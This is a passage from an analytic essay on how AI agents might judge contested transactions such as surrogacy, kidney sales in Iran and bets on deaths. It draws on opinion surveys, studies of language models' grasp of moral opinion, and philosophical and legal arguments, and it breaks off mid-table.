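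A national average can also match few people's views. If 60% of a population rated prostitution 1 (never justifiable) and the other 40% averaged 5.3, the national figure would be 2.7, close to Singapore's. An agent that assumed mild disapproval would misjudge both the majority and the many who think prostitution is sometimes justifiable.

Other facts about a person can predict their views as well as nationality does. In Roth and Wang's survey, people who attended religious services at least once a week were 15 percentage points less likely to support legal prostitution than others with similar characteristics. That is nearly as large as the 17-point difference between people living under permissive and restrictive laws. The gap between weekly attenders and others was about 10 points for surrogacy and about 8 for kidney exchange.

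### What a survey answer leaves out

A survey question covers a particular version of a transaction, and a principal may want a different one. Roth and Wang gave Erica a career reason for hiring a surrogate so that the exception some bans make for infertility wouldn't apply. Many couples hire surrogates because they can't have a child otherwise. Baron, Svingen and Leyva (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,552 people in the United Kingdom for *Surrogacy and Adoption*. They found broad support for surrogacy in general, and significantly more when one or both parents were infertile, according to the University of Birmingham's *Public acceptance of adoption and surrogacy methods increases if parents are infertile*. Roth and Wang's figures therefore probably understate support for surrogacy that an infertile couple would ask an agent to arrange.

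People's answers also depend on what they know. *Markets and Morals* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015) cites research in which people became more favourable to a regulated organ market after learning about the organ shortage. In a later experiment by the same economists, Americans' support for paying kidney donors rose with the number of extra transplants they could expect from it. The terms of the deal matter too. Erkut and Kübler extended their laboratory work to people living in Germany, and the Berlin School of Economics reports that kidney sales, like the laboratory deals, met the most rejection when the consequences were serious and there was little freedom to refuse. An agent with access to the contract can check for both conditions, and may learn more from that than from the average opinion in Germany.

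The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Everyone in Roth and Wang's survey read about surrogacy first, then prostitution, then kidney exchange. A kidney exchange that saves two lives might seem more acceptable right after a story about a man who pays an unemployed man's wife for sex.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Roth and Wang recruited people from commercial internet panels. In the Philippines, 51% of the sample were between 18 and 24, and 64% had a college degree. Neither age nor education had much effect on support, so this may not have distorted the results badly, but Filipinos who join internet panels may differ from other Filipinos in ways that the survey did not measure. The World Values Survey sends interviewers to people's homes, but some people may be reluctant to tell a stranger that they see nothing wrong with prostitution.

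The most common mistake would be to treat disapproval as support for a ban. Germans rated the ethics of surrogacy 45 out of 100 on average, but most still wanted it to be legal. The World Values Survey measures only whether people think an act is justifiable, so a low score shows moral disapproval but not the wish to stop others that defines repugnance. Even people who tell a pollster that something should be illegal might vote differently in a referendum, where, as Roth and Wang point out, rival campaigns would each frame the issue in their own way.

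### Testing what models know about moral opinion

An agent will probably rely on what its model learned in training unless its instructions require it to look up survey results. Hadi Mohammadi and colleagues at Utrecht University published three tests of that knowledge in 2025, each comparing models' estimates of moral opinion in many countries with the World Values Survey and Pew results.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi and colleagues tested small models that were already old, including GPT-2 and a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They gave each model pairs of sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", and measured which the model found more probable. The models' scores varied far less between countries than people's opinions did, with variances of 0.004 to 0.021 in the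 World Values Survey comparison, against 0.075 for the survey itself. The models also leaned towards calling the acts justifiable, whereas people on average leaned clearly the other way. The test directly measured whether the models' judgements differ between countries as much as people's do, although nobody would build a shopping agent on these models now.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to larger models. They reported correlations on a scale from −1 to +1, where 1 means that a model's scores rise and fall exactly in step with the survey's and 0 means no such relationship. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, reached 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on Pew. Some large models did worse than chance, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which scored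 −0.33 and −0.60 on the same two surveys.

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) reported the highest scores. They told 20 models to recall a country's main social norms about a topic, reason about whether people there would accept the behaviour, and then give a score. They did this five times for each of 1,357 combinations of country and topic, and averaged the scores. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus reached 0.90 and GPT-4o reached 0.89, while o1-mini, which OpenAI designed for reasoning, came last with 0.67.

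GPT-4o's correlation on the same survey was 0.50 in one study and 0.89 in another. The studies used different instructions and handled missing answers differently, so the correlation depends on the testing method as well as the model. An agent booking a clinic won't necessarily follow the three steps that produced the higher correlation.

Even a correlation of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because it pools topics and countries. Suppose that two countries hold these average views, and that a model gives the same answer for both:

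| | Theft | Divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 6 |
| Country B | 1 | 4 |
| Model's estimate for either country | 1 | 5 |

The correlation between the model's four estimates and the four real averages is 0.94, although the model missed the only difference between the countries. The correlation is high because its estimates reflect that people everywhere condemn theft more than divorce. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error, so a model that rated every act two points too leniently could still score 1.

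The size of the errors is more informative than the correlation. For prostitution, the best group of models in EvalMORAAL missed the national average by 0.315 on a scale from −1 to +1, or about 1.4 points on a 10-point scale. If countries differ over prostitution about as much as they do over the average topic, a program that gave every country the world average would miss by only about 1 point. A high correlation can therefore accompany errors as large as the differences an agent would be trying to detect. The comparison doesn't show that the models were useless, because countries may well differ more over prostitution than over the average topic. The same models did better on gambling, with an error of 0.201, and worst on political violence, with an error of 0.410.

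The models also did better on Western regions, where the average correlation was 0.82, than on others, where it was 0.61. The weakest results were for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. The researchers suggest that gaps in the training data may explain this. They asked all their questions in English, which may have put some models at a disadvantage. The Pew answers are from 2013, so a model that reflected later changes in opinion would score lower.

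### A newer model imitates Singaporeans

Those three studies tested models released up to 2025. Lam and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and asked it to imitate individual people. For each of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, they gave the model 14 facts, including age, sex, religion, ethnicity, home language, education and job. The model then answered survey questions 30 times in the role of that person. It answered them in small batches in one version and all at once in the other.

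Its national averages were often close to the real ones. Singaporeans rated prostitution 2.73 out of 10, and the simulated ones rated it 3.08 when answering in batches and 2.55 when answering everything at once. But the simulated public was too liberal about homosexuality and divorce. Its averages for divorce were 6.02 and 6.24, while the real one was 4.14. It was also too strict about benefits fraud, which real Singaporeans rated 2.51 and simulated ones 1.00.

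The model did much worse with individuals. On the moral questions, it gave the same answer as the real person only 41% to 43% of the time, depending on the version. Some of those matches were easy. Real Singaporeans' answers on theft averaged 1.33, so at least two thirds of them must have answered 1, "never justifiable". The simulated average was 1.00, so practically every simulated person gave that answer too. The simulated answers generally varied less than the real ones, so the model described typical Singaporeans better than it described the differences among them.

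Accuracy also varies by subgroup. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work in which such imitations were more accurate for Singaporeans who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. The stronger models that OpenAI and its competitors have released since March may do better, but no model can work out a person's view of prostitution from the 14 traits if people who share those traits disagree about it. An agent that knows only the principal's country has much less information.

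### Choosing who gets a kidney

A model could describe a country's opinions well and still choose differently from its people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine models and people decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney, when nobody pays for it. In one experiment, each patient's profile listed their age, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependent family members. The models faced the same 14 pairs of patients, in the same order, as participants in an earlier study, and went through the set 60 times.

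The models mostly agreed with the human majority in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed with it about dependents. When two patients differed only in how many relatives relied on them, most people favoured the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with people on these simple pairs but not when age and drinking also differed, so a model can share people's view of each consideration and still combine them differently. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people consider what a patient's death would do to a family, and that some models give this less weight.

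The models were also much more uniform than the people. About 17% of the human choices went against the majority for that pair of patients. For the models listed, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a separate test that offered the option of a coin flip, people chose it much more often than the models did. Training the models on a small set of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express more indecision, though still not in the way that people do.

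Comparing 17% with 0.2% is slightly unfair because it compares many people with one model that answers repeatedly. One person who judged the same pair of patients 60 times might be just as consistent. But many principals can use agents built on the same model, which would settle nearly all their cases in the same way if left to its own judgment. That consistency could mislead a principal into thinking that reasonable people agree.

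The study did not compare countries, and choosing between patients differs from deciding whether to arrange a sale. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a model's choices will match moral opinion just because the model can describe that opinion accurately.

### What an agent can infer from its principal's country

Knowing the principal's country is most useful for identifying which laws to check, though the Italian surrogacy ban shows that citizenship can matter as much as residence. It is much less useful for guessing what the principal thinks, especially after they have asked for something specific.

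Suppose that only 30% of people in a country approve of paid surrogacy, and that those who approve are 20 times as likely as the others to ask an agent to arrange it. Among the people who ask, the ratio of approvers to disapprovers is

(0.30 × 20) : (0.70 × 1) = 6 : 0.7,

so about 90% of them approve. In a country where 60% of people approve, the figure is 97%. The factor of 20 is invented, and people sometimes buy things they disapprove of. Still, national opinion has changed from 30% to 60%, and the agent's estimate of its principal's view has hardly moved. If a Filipino or an American asks for something that most of their compatriots would ban, the request is much better evidence of that person's attitude than a survey of their compatriots. The survey remains evidence about third parties, and whether their majority opinion should bind an agent is a separate question.

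National opinion is more useful to an agent when the instructions are open-ended. A principal who says "maximize profit on prediction markets" has not said which bets they would be ashamed of. If the agent knows that most people in the principal's country disapprove of gambling on a certain subject, it has good reason to ask the principal about that subject rather than assume the answer. Even when 75% of a country agrees, an agent that assumes everyone holds the majority view will be wrong about one principal in four.

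National averages are more useful when the principal is a company worried about how the public will react. Differences between individuals largely cancel out across 10,000 customers, so a national figure can predict their overall reaction much better than any one customer's. The agent should take that figure from a recent survey about that transaction if there is one. A survey matters most for a company with customers in Nigeria or Pakistan, since the models in EvalMORAAL were least accurate about sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

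## Paid kidneys and the arguments from exploitation and corruption

An agent can learn from surveys how many people object to a transaction, but not whether their objections are sound. For kidney sales, that depends partly on what happens to the sellers. Iran is the only country where a patient can legally buy a kidney from a living person, so nearly all the evidence on legal sales comes from there.

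Other countries allow payment for some parts of the body but not others. The United States has prohibited "valuable consideration" for transplant organs since 1984. A 2020 rule lets a federal programme reimburse living donors for lost wages and child care, according to the Cato Institute, but donors still can't make a profit. But American companies may pay people for blood plasma, which the body replaces, and women who provide eggs for fertility treatment usually receive thousands of dollars. *Transplant problems and public support for organ donation* (2026), a post on a market design blog, quotes a count of more than 94,000 Americans waiting for a kidney, compared with some 28,000 kidney transplants in 2025.

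### How a sale works in Iran

Iran began its programme in 1988, after revolution, war and sanctions had left its dialysis centres short of money and equipment. According to *How a compensated kidney donation program facilitates the sale of human organs*, surgeons there had transplanted only 112 kidneys between 1967 and 1985. The state was helping patients travel abroad for surgery if they could bring a related donor.

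*Kidneys for Sale* (Moeindarbari and Feizi, 2022) describes the present procedure. A patient with kidney failure and no willing relative takes a doctor's letter to the provincial branch of the Kidney Foundation, a charity run by volunteers, and joins its waiting list. A would-be seller, who must be between 18 and 40, has preliminary medical tests and submits notarized consent from themselves and their family. The foundation keeps a separate list for each of the four blood types and pairs the seller with the first patient on the relevant list whose tissue matches. Buyers and sellers can also find each other through advertisements, but they must still register with the foundation, because transplant centres accept only sellers it refers.

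The two sides then negotiate. The foundation announces a national minimum price every few years, and the patient may agree to pay more. The patient pays through the foundation, which writes to a university hospital. The hospital performs the operation at the government's expense, and the medical team takes no share of the price.

Moeindarbari and Feizi examined the records of 436 pairs in Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, from April 2011 to March 2018. A typical seller there received:

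| Who provides it | What it is | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | official minimum price | 98 million rials (about $3,200) |
| Patient | negotiated extra | 37 million rials (about $1,200) |
| Government | fixed "gift of altruism" | 10 million rials (about $150 by 2022) |
| Government | medical cover | one year after surgery |

Young men who still owe military service are also exempt from it. The government's cash payment was worth about $1,200 when it began, but it has lost most of its value to inflation, so the patient now pays nearly the whole cost. The patient's payment came to less than two years' pay at the minimum wage.

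The sellers were mostly married men of about 30 with eight years of schooling. But the buyers were hardly an elite, since 47% of the patients were unemployed, and the foundation subsidizes those who can't afford a kidney. The programme also prohibits transplant tourism, so rich foreigners can't lawfully travel to Iran to buy a kidney from an Iranian.

Practice varies by city. In Mashhad, the foundation warns would-be sellers about the medical consequences, tries to solve their money problems in other ways and creates legal obstacles to the sale, and most drop out. In Shiraz, the authorities forbade payments above the official price. Buyers and sellers there sign a statement that they will not exchange extra money, then do so secretly.

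Many people also offer their organs outside the official system. Son Dakika's *Tahran'da 'Böbrek Sokağı'* (2026) describes a street in central Tehran that locals call "Kidney Street" because of the advertisements on its walls. It reports that a 30-year-old courier turned down 1.5 billion tomans (15 billion rials, after years of inflation) because it would not cover his debts. Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language outlet, cites a count by the broadcaster Iran International of more than 600 advertisements on one Telegram channel between May and October, 498 of which offered a kidney. Jalalipour's *«فروش فقط به قاچاقچی»*, a report for Radio Farda, quotes a young man who says he will sell only to a trafficker and wants a foreign buyer so that he can charge in dollars. An agent that searched the internet for a seller could easily find people like him before it found the foundation.

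### What became of the sellers

Kidney sellers' satisfaction varies widely between studies, and when they were questioned probably explains much of the difference. *Compensated Living Kidney Donation in Iran* reports on 600 donors, nearly all unrelated to the recipient, who answered before they left hospital. It found that 86.5% were completely satisfied and 1.5% felt regret. In a study of 60 donors cited in *A fair exchange*, an argument for paying donors in England, 22% regretted donating. Zargooshi's *Iranian kidney donors* (2001) covered 300 people in the western city of Kermanshah. Of these, 75% said that selling had not achieved their goals at all, and 76% thought the country should ban kidney sales. Given another chance, 60% would rather borrow from a usurer and 39% would rather beg.

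A man who is still in hospital doesn't yet know whether the money will clear his debts, so the 86.5% is weak evidence of how his life will go. But Zargooshi's results probably overstate the harm. Kermanshah was very poor, many of the sellers had their operations before the government regulated the trade, and Zargooshi had no comparison group of equally poor people who had kept both kidneys. An agent dealing with a seller in Mashhad in 2026 shouldn't rely much on either number.

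The medical evidence has a similar gap. In *Comparison of Health Status and Quality of Life*, Fallahzadeh, Jafari and colleagues compared paid Iranian donors with people who had given a kidney to a relative. The paid donors rated their general health and social life lower, and more of them had small amounts of protein in their urine, an early sign of kidney disease. Blood pressure did not differ between the two groups. Since both groups had lost a kidney, the operation alone can't explain the differences. Poverty before the sale or poor care afterwards might explain them.

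Every donor, paid or not, takes on some long-term risk. Moeindarbari and Feizi cite research in which donors had higher rates of kidney failure, heart disease and death than healthy people who could have donated but did not. These dangers can take many years to appear, but the government's medical cover ends after one year. In *Kidneys for Sale?*, a commentary on the Mashhad study, Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear whether anyone guarantees sellers lifelong follow-up. Stigma also discourages some sellers from going back to a doctor.

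The programme has clearly helped patients. Moeindarbari and Feizi report that patients in Iran still wait for months, but the average wait in the United States was around four and a half years when American researchers looked at it in 2018. Some accounts, including *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation*, go too far in saying that Iran has no waiting list.

### The exploitation objection

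The philosopher Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), gives the exploitation objection its most careful form. Satz calls some markets "noxious" and looks for the cause both in the condition of the people who trade and in the results. Applied to a kidney sale, the argument has three premises:

- weak agency: the seller doesn't understand what the sale involves, or somebody else is really making the decision;
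- vulnerability: the seller is so needy that they will accept almost any terms;
- harmful outcomes: the sale leaves the seller, or society, much worse off.

Satz thinks a market can be noxious if it does badly enough on even one of these. She doesn't conclude that the state should ban every noxious market, because regulation sometimes works better.

The standard reply is that someone who chooses to sell a kidney must think it better than begging, borrowing or defaulting, so a ban takes away the option they prefer and leaves them with the others. This is a serious reply, but its strength varies from premise to premise.

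Against weak agency it is at its weakest, because it assumes that the seller knows what they are choosing. Suppose a man would gain the equivalent of $10,000 from clearing his debts, and that he would pay $4,000 to avoid the surgery, the later risks and the stigma. If *p* is the probability that the sale really clears the debts, he can expect to gain

*p* × 10,000 − 4,000

dollars, so selling makes sense only if *p* is above 0.4. If he believes that it is 0.8, he expects to be $4,000 better off. But if it is really 0.25, which is about the best that Zargooshi's results would allow, his expected loss is $1,500, and a ban would have spared him that. The same ban would have cost a better-placed seller $4,000. Accurate advice helps the first man without hurting the second, which is a good argument for Mashhad's warnings and not much of an argument for prohibition.

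The reply to the argument from vulnerability is much stronger. A desperate person has the most to lose from a ban, and as Moeindarbari and Feizi point out, the kidney market did not make the sellers poor. Still, a deal can benefit someone and treat them unfairly. Suppose a seller would accept anything over $4,000 and a dying patient would pay up to $20,000. At $4,400, which was about the average price in Mashhad, they gain $16,000 between them, of which the seller gets $400. A ban would take away even that $400, so if the complaint is that the seller's need has driven down the price, the obvious remedy is to raise it.

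Satz makes a further argument that the reply does not address. Once people can sell kidneys, lenders may start to treat a kidney as security for a loan. A poor woman who would never sell hers might then find it harder to borrow than a neighbour who would. The market would then have worsened her options even though she took no part in it. One sale has almost no effect on local lending, so an agent arranging a single purchase could reasonably set this argument aside, but the developer of an agent that arranged thousands would need to take it into account.

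The third premise, harm, depends on what we compare the sale with. Krawiec and the economist Philip Cook argue, in work summarized in Krawiec's 2022 review, that donating a kidney is less dangerous than professional football or boxing, and that donors are better informed about the risks than players are. Ambagtsheer and colleagues suggest comparing legal sellers with people who sell on the black market. Iranian sellers appear to be exploited less severely than black-market sellers, partly because a legal seller can report mistreatment without fear of prosecution. Both comparisons count against a ban, but neither makes it acceptable to buy from someone who will have no doctor after the first year.

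So the reply refutes the claim that buying a kidney from a poor person is always exploitation. But a sale may still be exploitative if the seller misunderstood the risks, or if the buyer used a debt deadline to push down the price. Two sales under the same law can differ in these ways.

### The corruption objection

Many critics would object to the sale of a kidney even if the seller were well informed, well paid and seen by a good doctor every year for life. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that we properly value different things in different ways. We use tools, but we respect persons and love our children, and it is a mistake to treat a person as we would treat a tool. Michael Sandel applies a similar idea to kidneys in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). On this view, a market in organs encourages people to see one another as collections of spare parts.

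The corruption objection justifies blocking a sale only if there is a right way to value the human body and payment expresses or encourages a wrong one. Unless the purchase is wrong in itself, the wrong attitude must also spread to people outside the sale and do enough harm there to outweigh the benefit to the patient and the seller.

The reply that a ban removes a poor person's best option doesn't refute these objections, because payment may also damage how everybody sees the body. But critics have to show that the harms of payment outweigh both the seller's gain and the saving of the patient's life.

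In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if people may give something away, they may also sell it. They reject the idea that payment expresses a wrong attitude, because they think the meaning of a payment is a convention. They recall Herodotus's story of the Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and the Callatiae, who ate theirs. Each people was horrified by the other's custom, though both were showing respect. A society could likewise come to see money for a kidney as a mark of gratitude. If treating such payment as an insult leads to thousands of deaths, Brennan and Jaworski think we have reason to change the convention.

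Brennan and Jaworski are probably right that the meaning of paying for a kidney is conventional, but this helps an agent less than it helps a reformer, because an agent has to act under the current convention. Someone who uses an insult can't excuse it by pointing out that the word could have come to mean something else. Iranian sellers likewise live with the stigma that exists now. Brennan and Jaworski's argument also applies only to what payment expresses. If paying for kidneys made people care less about one another, that harm would still matter even if it came about through a convention.

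Whether payment has such effects is a question for research, and Krawiec complains that the critics have done very little. Anderson wrote that wide acceptance of surrogacy "could psychologically threaten all children," and others predicted that women would come to see all their personal qualities as having a price. Since then, some countries and American states have permitted paid surrogacy, paid sex and paid egg donation for decades while others have banned them. Critics could have compared these places to look for the damage, but Krawiec says that they haven't and that there is no obvious sign of any. Krawiec quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's remark that people still appear to fall in love in the Netherlands and Germany, where prostitution is legal.

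That is a fair challenge, though a gradual change in how people regard each other would be hard to detect, and few researchers have tried. Krawiec thinks it odd to call an effect too subtle to observe yet dangerous enough to justify stopping exchanges that save lives. It seems reasonable to ask critics for more evidence when a patient will die without the transplant than when a customer only wants a cheaper service.

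Iran provides a partial test of the prediction that payment drives out unpaid donation. The foundation's records contain very few unpaid donors, which Moeindarbari and Feizi took as confirmation. But the foundation serves patients who have no relative willing to donate, so its records omit most people who would give a kidney to a relative unpaid. After parliament approved donation from the dead in 2000, the share of transplants that used such kidneys rose to more than half. Paying living sellers evidently did not stop families from donating the kidneys of dead relatives, though we can't tell how many more would have done so without those payments.

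Krawiec also suggests why the expected damage has not appeared. People who take part in a contested exchange usually work hard to make it look like something other than a sale, which preserves the belief that bodies are not merchandise. American egg donors receive thousands of dollars, but clinics describe the money as thanks for a priceless gift, and staff show distaste for women who seem too interested in the money. Iran calls kidney sellers "donors" and the government's payment to them a "gift of altruism."

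The gift language matters for the exploitation objection because a woman who has learned that good donors don't ask about money will find it harder to ask for more. Krawiec finds the framing troubling because it relies on stereotypes of generous women that the sperm market does without. An agent that copied a clinic's tactful wording might make everyone more comfortable while reducing what the donor is paid.

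### Who pays, and how many lives it saves

If people opposed paid kidneys only because they believed payment corrupts, the details of the payment should hardly matter to them. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) tested how much those details matter to Americans. In late 2017, they surveyed a sample of 2,666 US residents that matched the population in sex, age, race and education. Everyone first read an explanation of kidney failure, the surgery, the shortage and the current law.

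The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of eight systems for paying donors. The systems combined two amounts ($30,000 or $100,000), two forms (cash, or benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers) and two payers (a public agency or the patient). When the agency paid, it also allocated the kidneys by medical urgency, tissue match, waiting time and similar criteria. Each person chose between their assigned system and the current one five times. The first time, they were to assume that payment produced no extra transplants, so about half of the annual demand was met. By the fifth, they were to assume that the paid system met all of the demand.

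| Who pays the donor | Support with no extra transplants | Support if every patient gets a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | 64% | 77% |
| Patient | 49% | 63% |

Support rose by about 2.6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in transplants. But who paid mattered more than ending the shortage. A system that met all demand but had patients pay won 63% support, compared with 64% for one that had an agency pay but produced no additional kidneys. Neither the amount paid nor the choice between cash and benefits made a significant difference to support.

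These averages include people who disagree completely. About 46% favoured payment at every level of supply, and 21% opposed it at every level. Another 18% were opposed at first but changed their minds once payment produced enough transplants. They were weighing lives against their discomfort, so a fact about supply could persuade them, though it would not have moved the 21%.

Half the participants also rated the systems on six moral principles, including exploitation, human dignity and fairness to patients. Their biggest worry about payment by patients was that it would be unfair to other patients, presumably those with less money, whereas Satz's objection concerns the seller. About 30% thought that the present, unpaid system exploits donors at least moderately, so an exchange can be criticized as exploitative even when the donor isn't paid.

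The survey was hypothetical, but the researchers added a small test with real money, offering participants $1 to authorize a $1 donation to a foundation that supports wider compensation for donors. Only 21% of those who always opposed payment took the offer, compared with 43% of the others. Most of the firm opponents were therefore willing to give up a small amount of money for their view, which the survey questions hadn't required.

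*The Morality of Market Exchanges*, a 2026 chapter by the same economists, puts results like these into a general framework. People judge a contested market by weighing autonomy, fairness and efficiency against each other, and their judgment depends on how the market works as well as on what it sells. The chapter highlights whether the rules separate compensation from allocation. In an ordinary sale, paying the donor also decides who gets the kidney. If a public agency pays the donor and allocates the kidney by need, the donor can earn money without any patient buying a place in the queue.

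In Iran, a foundation's queue matches patients with sellers, but each patient then has to agree on a price with the seller. Moeindarbari and Feizi propose making the government the only buyer, and they expect savings on dialysis to cover the cost. Ambagtsheer and colleagues see the appeal of ending bargaining between patients and sellers, but add that the change would do nothing about the poverty that leads people to sell.

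### Rich buyers and low prices

A buyer's wealth makes a sale look worse to third parties, as the kidney experiment showed. The effect ran in the same direction in all five contested exchanges that Hild and Schmidhäuser tested, including prostitution, surrogacy, high-interest lending and the waste trade. On average, inequality raised opposition by about 7 percentage points, or roughly a fifth.

The researchers then set the kidney's price at either $15,000 or $150,000. The price made little difference to opposition when buyer and seller had equal incomes, but when the buyer was richer, the low price drew about 10 points more opposition than the high one. Participants also rated the sale as more exploitative when the buyer was richer, but not when both were poor, so they did not see the seller's poverty in itself as exploitation.

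One result fits this explanation badly. Opposition was about as high when the buyer had an income of $1 million and the seller earned $100,000, and it is hard to describe that seller as desperate. People may dislike the idea that a richer person can buy a poorer person's organ, which is closer to the corruption objection or to the worry about fairness among patients.

These findings favor paying poor sellers more, which both lowers third-party opposition and helps the seller. An agent could also reduce disapproval by matching poor sellers only with poor buyers, but this would be a mistake because it would leave the sellers with customers who could pay them less. Raising the price has a limit, because a very large sum can tempt someone to ignore a medical risk. Good information about the risk protects against that better than a low price does.

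### What an agent could find out

Suppose an Iranian patient's family asks an agent to find a kidney seller and agree on terms. The agent can check most of what the exploitation objection depends on, regardless of who is responsible for the deal, but it can't check whether the sale will slightly change how Iranians think about the body.

The agent could first check what the seller knows. A signed consent form is weak evidence, since people in Shiraz readily signed false statements to get a sale through. The agent could instead ask for confirmation that someone with no stake in the sale has explained the long-term risks, and that the seller could repeat them in their own words. It could also ask whether the seller has a realistic idea of what the money will do, since a price of 1.5 billion tomans, for example, would not clear debts of 3 billion.

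The seller's alternatives are harder to establish. An agent can ask whether the foundation or another charity has offered help with the debt, and whether the seller has time to consider the offer. It should also look for signs that a lender or relative is making the decision. But a seller who suspects that admitting to a debt will end the deal has a reason to hide it. The debt alone would not show that the sale is wrong, for the reason given in the reply to Satz. It matters more whether the seller could refuse without something terrible happening.

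Aftercare is easier, because the agent can do something about it. The law provides one year of it. The agent can find out who will pay for a check-up in the second year and the tenth, and if nobody will, it can suggest that the family put money aside for this as part of the price.

Finally, the agent can examine how the two sides arrive at the price. In Mashhad, prices ranged from 50 million to 450 million rials. After adjustment for inflation, the year, the ages and education of the two parties and whether they were related explained only about a tenth of the variation. Ambagtsheer and colleagues say that prices depend on how well people bargain, which an AI agent would change. In Anthropic's office market, a stronger model paid less for the same item. A family with such an agent would have a large advantage over an indebted courier negotiating alone. The agent would have asked about the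 courier's debts in order to protect him, but his answers would add to the family's advantage by showing when he had to pay and how hard it would be for him to refuse.

An agent buying donor eggs for an American couple would face a milder form of the same difficulty. It could ask who explained the hormone treatment to the donor, whether she could withdraw, who would pay if she fell ill later, and whether she negotiated her fee or the clinic presented it as a thank-you. If the clinic set the fee, the couple could offer more.

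## Betting on deaths

Unlike someone who sells a kidney, a person whose death others bet on usually has no part in the transaction, gets nothing from it and may never hear of it. Legislators and judges have dealt with such bets for 250 years, at first in the form of life insurance.

### Insurance on strangers' lives

In eighteenth-century London, anyone could buy a life insurance policy on anyone else. If the buyer had no connection with the insured person, the policy was a bet that that person would die within the term. Underwriters quoted premiums on politicians, and on George II when he led his army into battle. Geoffrey Clark's history *Betting on Lives* (1999) recounts that in 1765, when some 800 German migrants were stranded without food or shelter on the edge of the city, speculators bet on how many would die within a week.

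Parliament responded with the Life Assurance Act 1774, whose preamble condemns "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act voided any policy whose buyer had no stake in the insured person's survival. Lawyers call this stake an insurable interest. The Act also required the policy to name whoever would benefit, and limited the payout to the value of their interest. Someone who had lent a merchant £500 could insure the merchant's life for £500, but not £5,000.

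Parliament objected to gambling, but the requirement also reduces the temptation to murder. A wife who depends on her husband's income loses it when he dies, and the policy only makes up for that loss. A stranger with the same policy loses nothing and has a financial reason to hope the husband dies early. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court called this a "sinister counter interest".

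Yet the court let a stranger collect in that case. John Burchard, who needed money for an operation, had sold his policy to a doctor for $100 and a promise to pay the remaining premiums. Holmes reasoned that a policy taken out honestly was property, and that forbidding its sale would make it worth less to its owner. Investors still buy policies from old or sick people, and they earn more the sooner the seller dies.

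Insurance law still allows a financial reward for a death, but it mostly limits the reward to people who would also lose something by the death, and it relies on knowing who they are. A court can deny the payout to a beneficiary who murdered the insured, because the insurer has the beneficiary's name. An exchange that allows anonymous accounts can't apply that rule.

### The Policy Analysis Market

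In 2003, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was about to open a small prediction market on the Middle East called the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would have forecast the economic health, civil stability and military activity of eight countries each quarter, and how US policy might change them. The project's website also showed a sample screen with a few more dramatic events, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat.

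On July 28, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference about the screen. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded.

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, has defended it ever since. He says the senators misdescribed a project that was mainly about ordinary political and economic trends, and that traders could have staked only tens of dollars, too little to finance or motivate an attack. A terrorist who wanted to profit from an attack could already make far more by betting against airline shares. The 9/11 Commission investigated suspicious trades of that kind and found innocent explanations for them.

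In *Designing Real Terrorism Futures* (2006), Hanson considered how a market that did cover terrorism might work. It could limit stakes so that nobody had much reason to cause an attack, and hide some prices from the public so that attackers couldn't learn which targets worried the authorities.

Hanson's reply about stakes was good for a market that small, but it doesn't apply to commercial exchanges. The CFTC, which supervises Kalshi, put trading on its registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025. Small stakes would not have satisfied Wyden anyway, because he also objected to a government running bets on atrocities at all.

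The quarrel mixed up three complaints. A bet may reward somebody for causing a death, it may tempt people to sell or exploit secrets, and it may be wrong to profit from a death even if the bet does neither. These complaints need separate treatment because changing a contract's wording can address one without addressing the others.

### When a bet would reward a killer

A trader who buys *N* "Yes" contracts on a death at an average price of *p* dollars pays *Np*. If the person dies, each contract pays $1, so the gain is

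*N* − *Np* = *N*(1 − *p*).

If each contract pays $1 when the person dies, $50,000 buys a million contracts at 5 cents, for a potential gain of $950,000. At 90 cents, the same $50,000 buys about 55,600 contracts, for a potential gain of only about $5,600. The potential reward is therefore largest for the deaths that people least expect.

No trader can buy a million contracts at 5 cents unless others are willing to sell that many at that price. Suppose the price starts at 5 cents and rises by a cent for every 10,000 contracts bought. A trader who bought 400,000 would push the price to 45 cents and pay 25 cents on average, for a possible gain of $300,000. Even a billionaire who kept buying until the price reached $1 could gain no more than about $451,000. In a thinner market, where every 100 contracts bought raise the price by a cent, the most anyone could gain is about $4,500.

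The trader's power over the event matters as much as the money. Once someone holds the contracts, the purchase price is already spent, whatever they do next. A violent act then raises their expected payout by *N* times the increase in the probability of death. The invented numbers below show how much this gain can vary.

| The contract pays if | Who might act | Contracts held | Rise in probability | Expected reward |
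|---|---|---|---|---|
| a head of state dies this year | an ordinary trader | 400,000 | 0.00001 | $4 |
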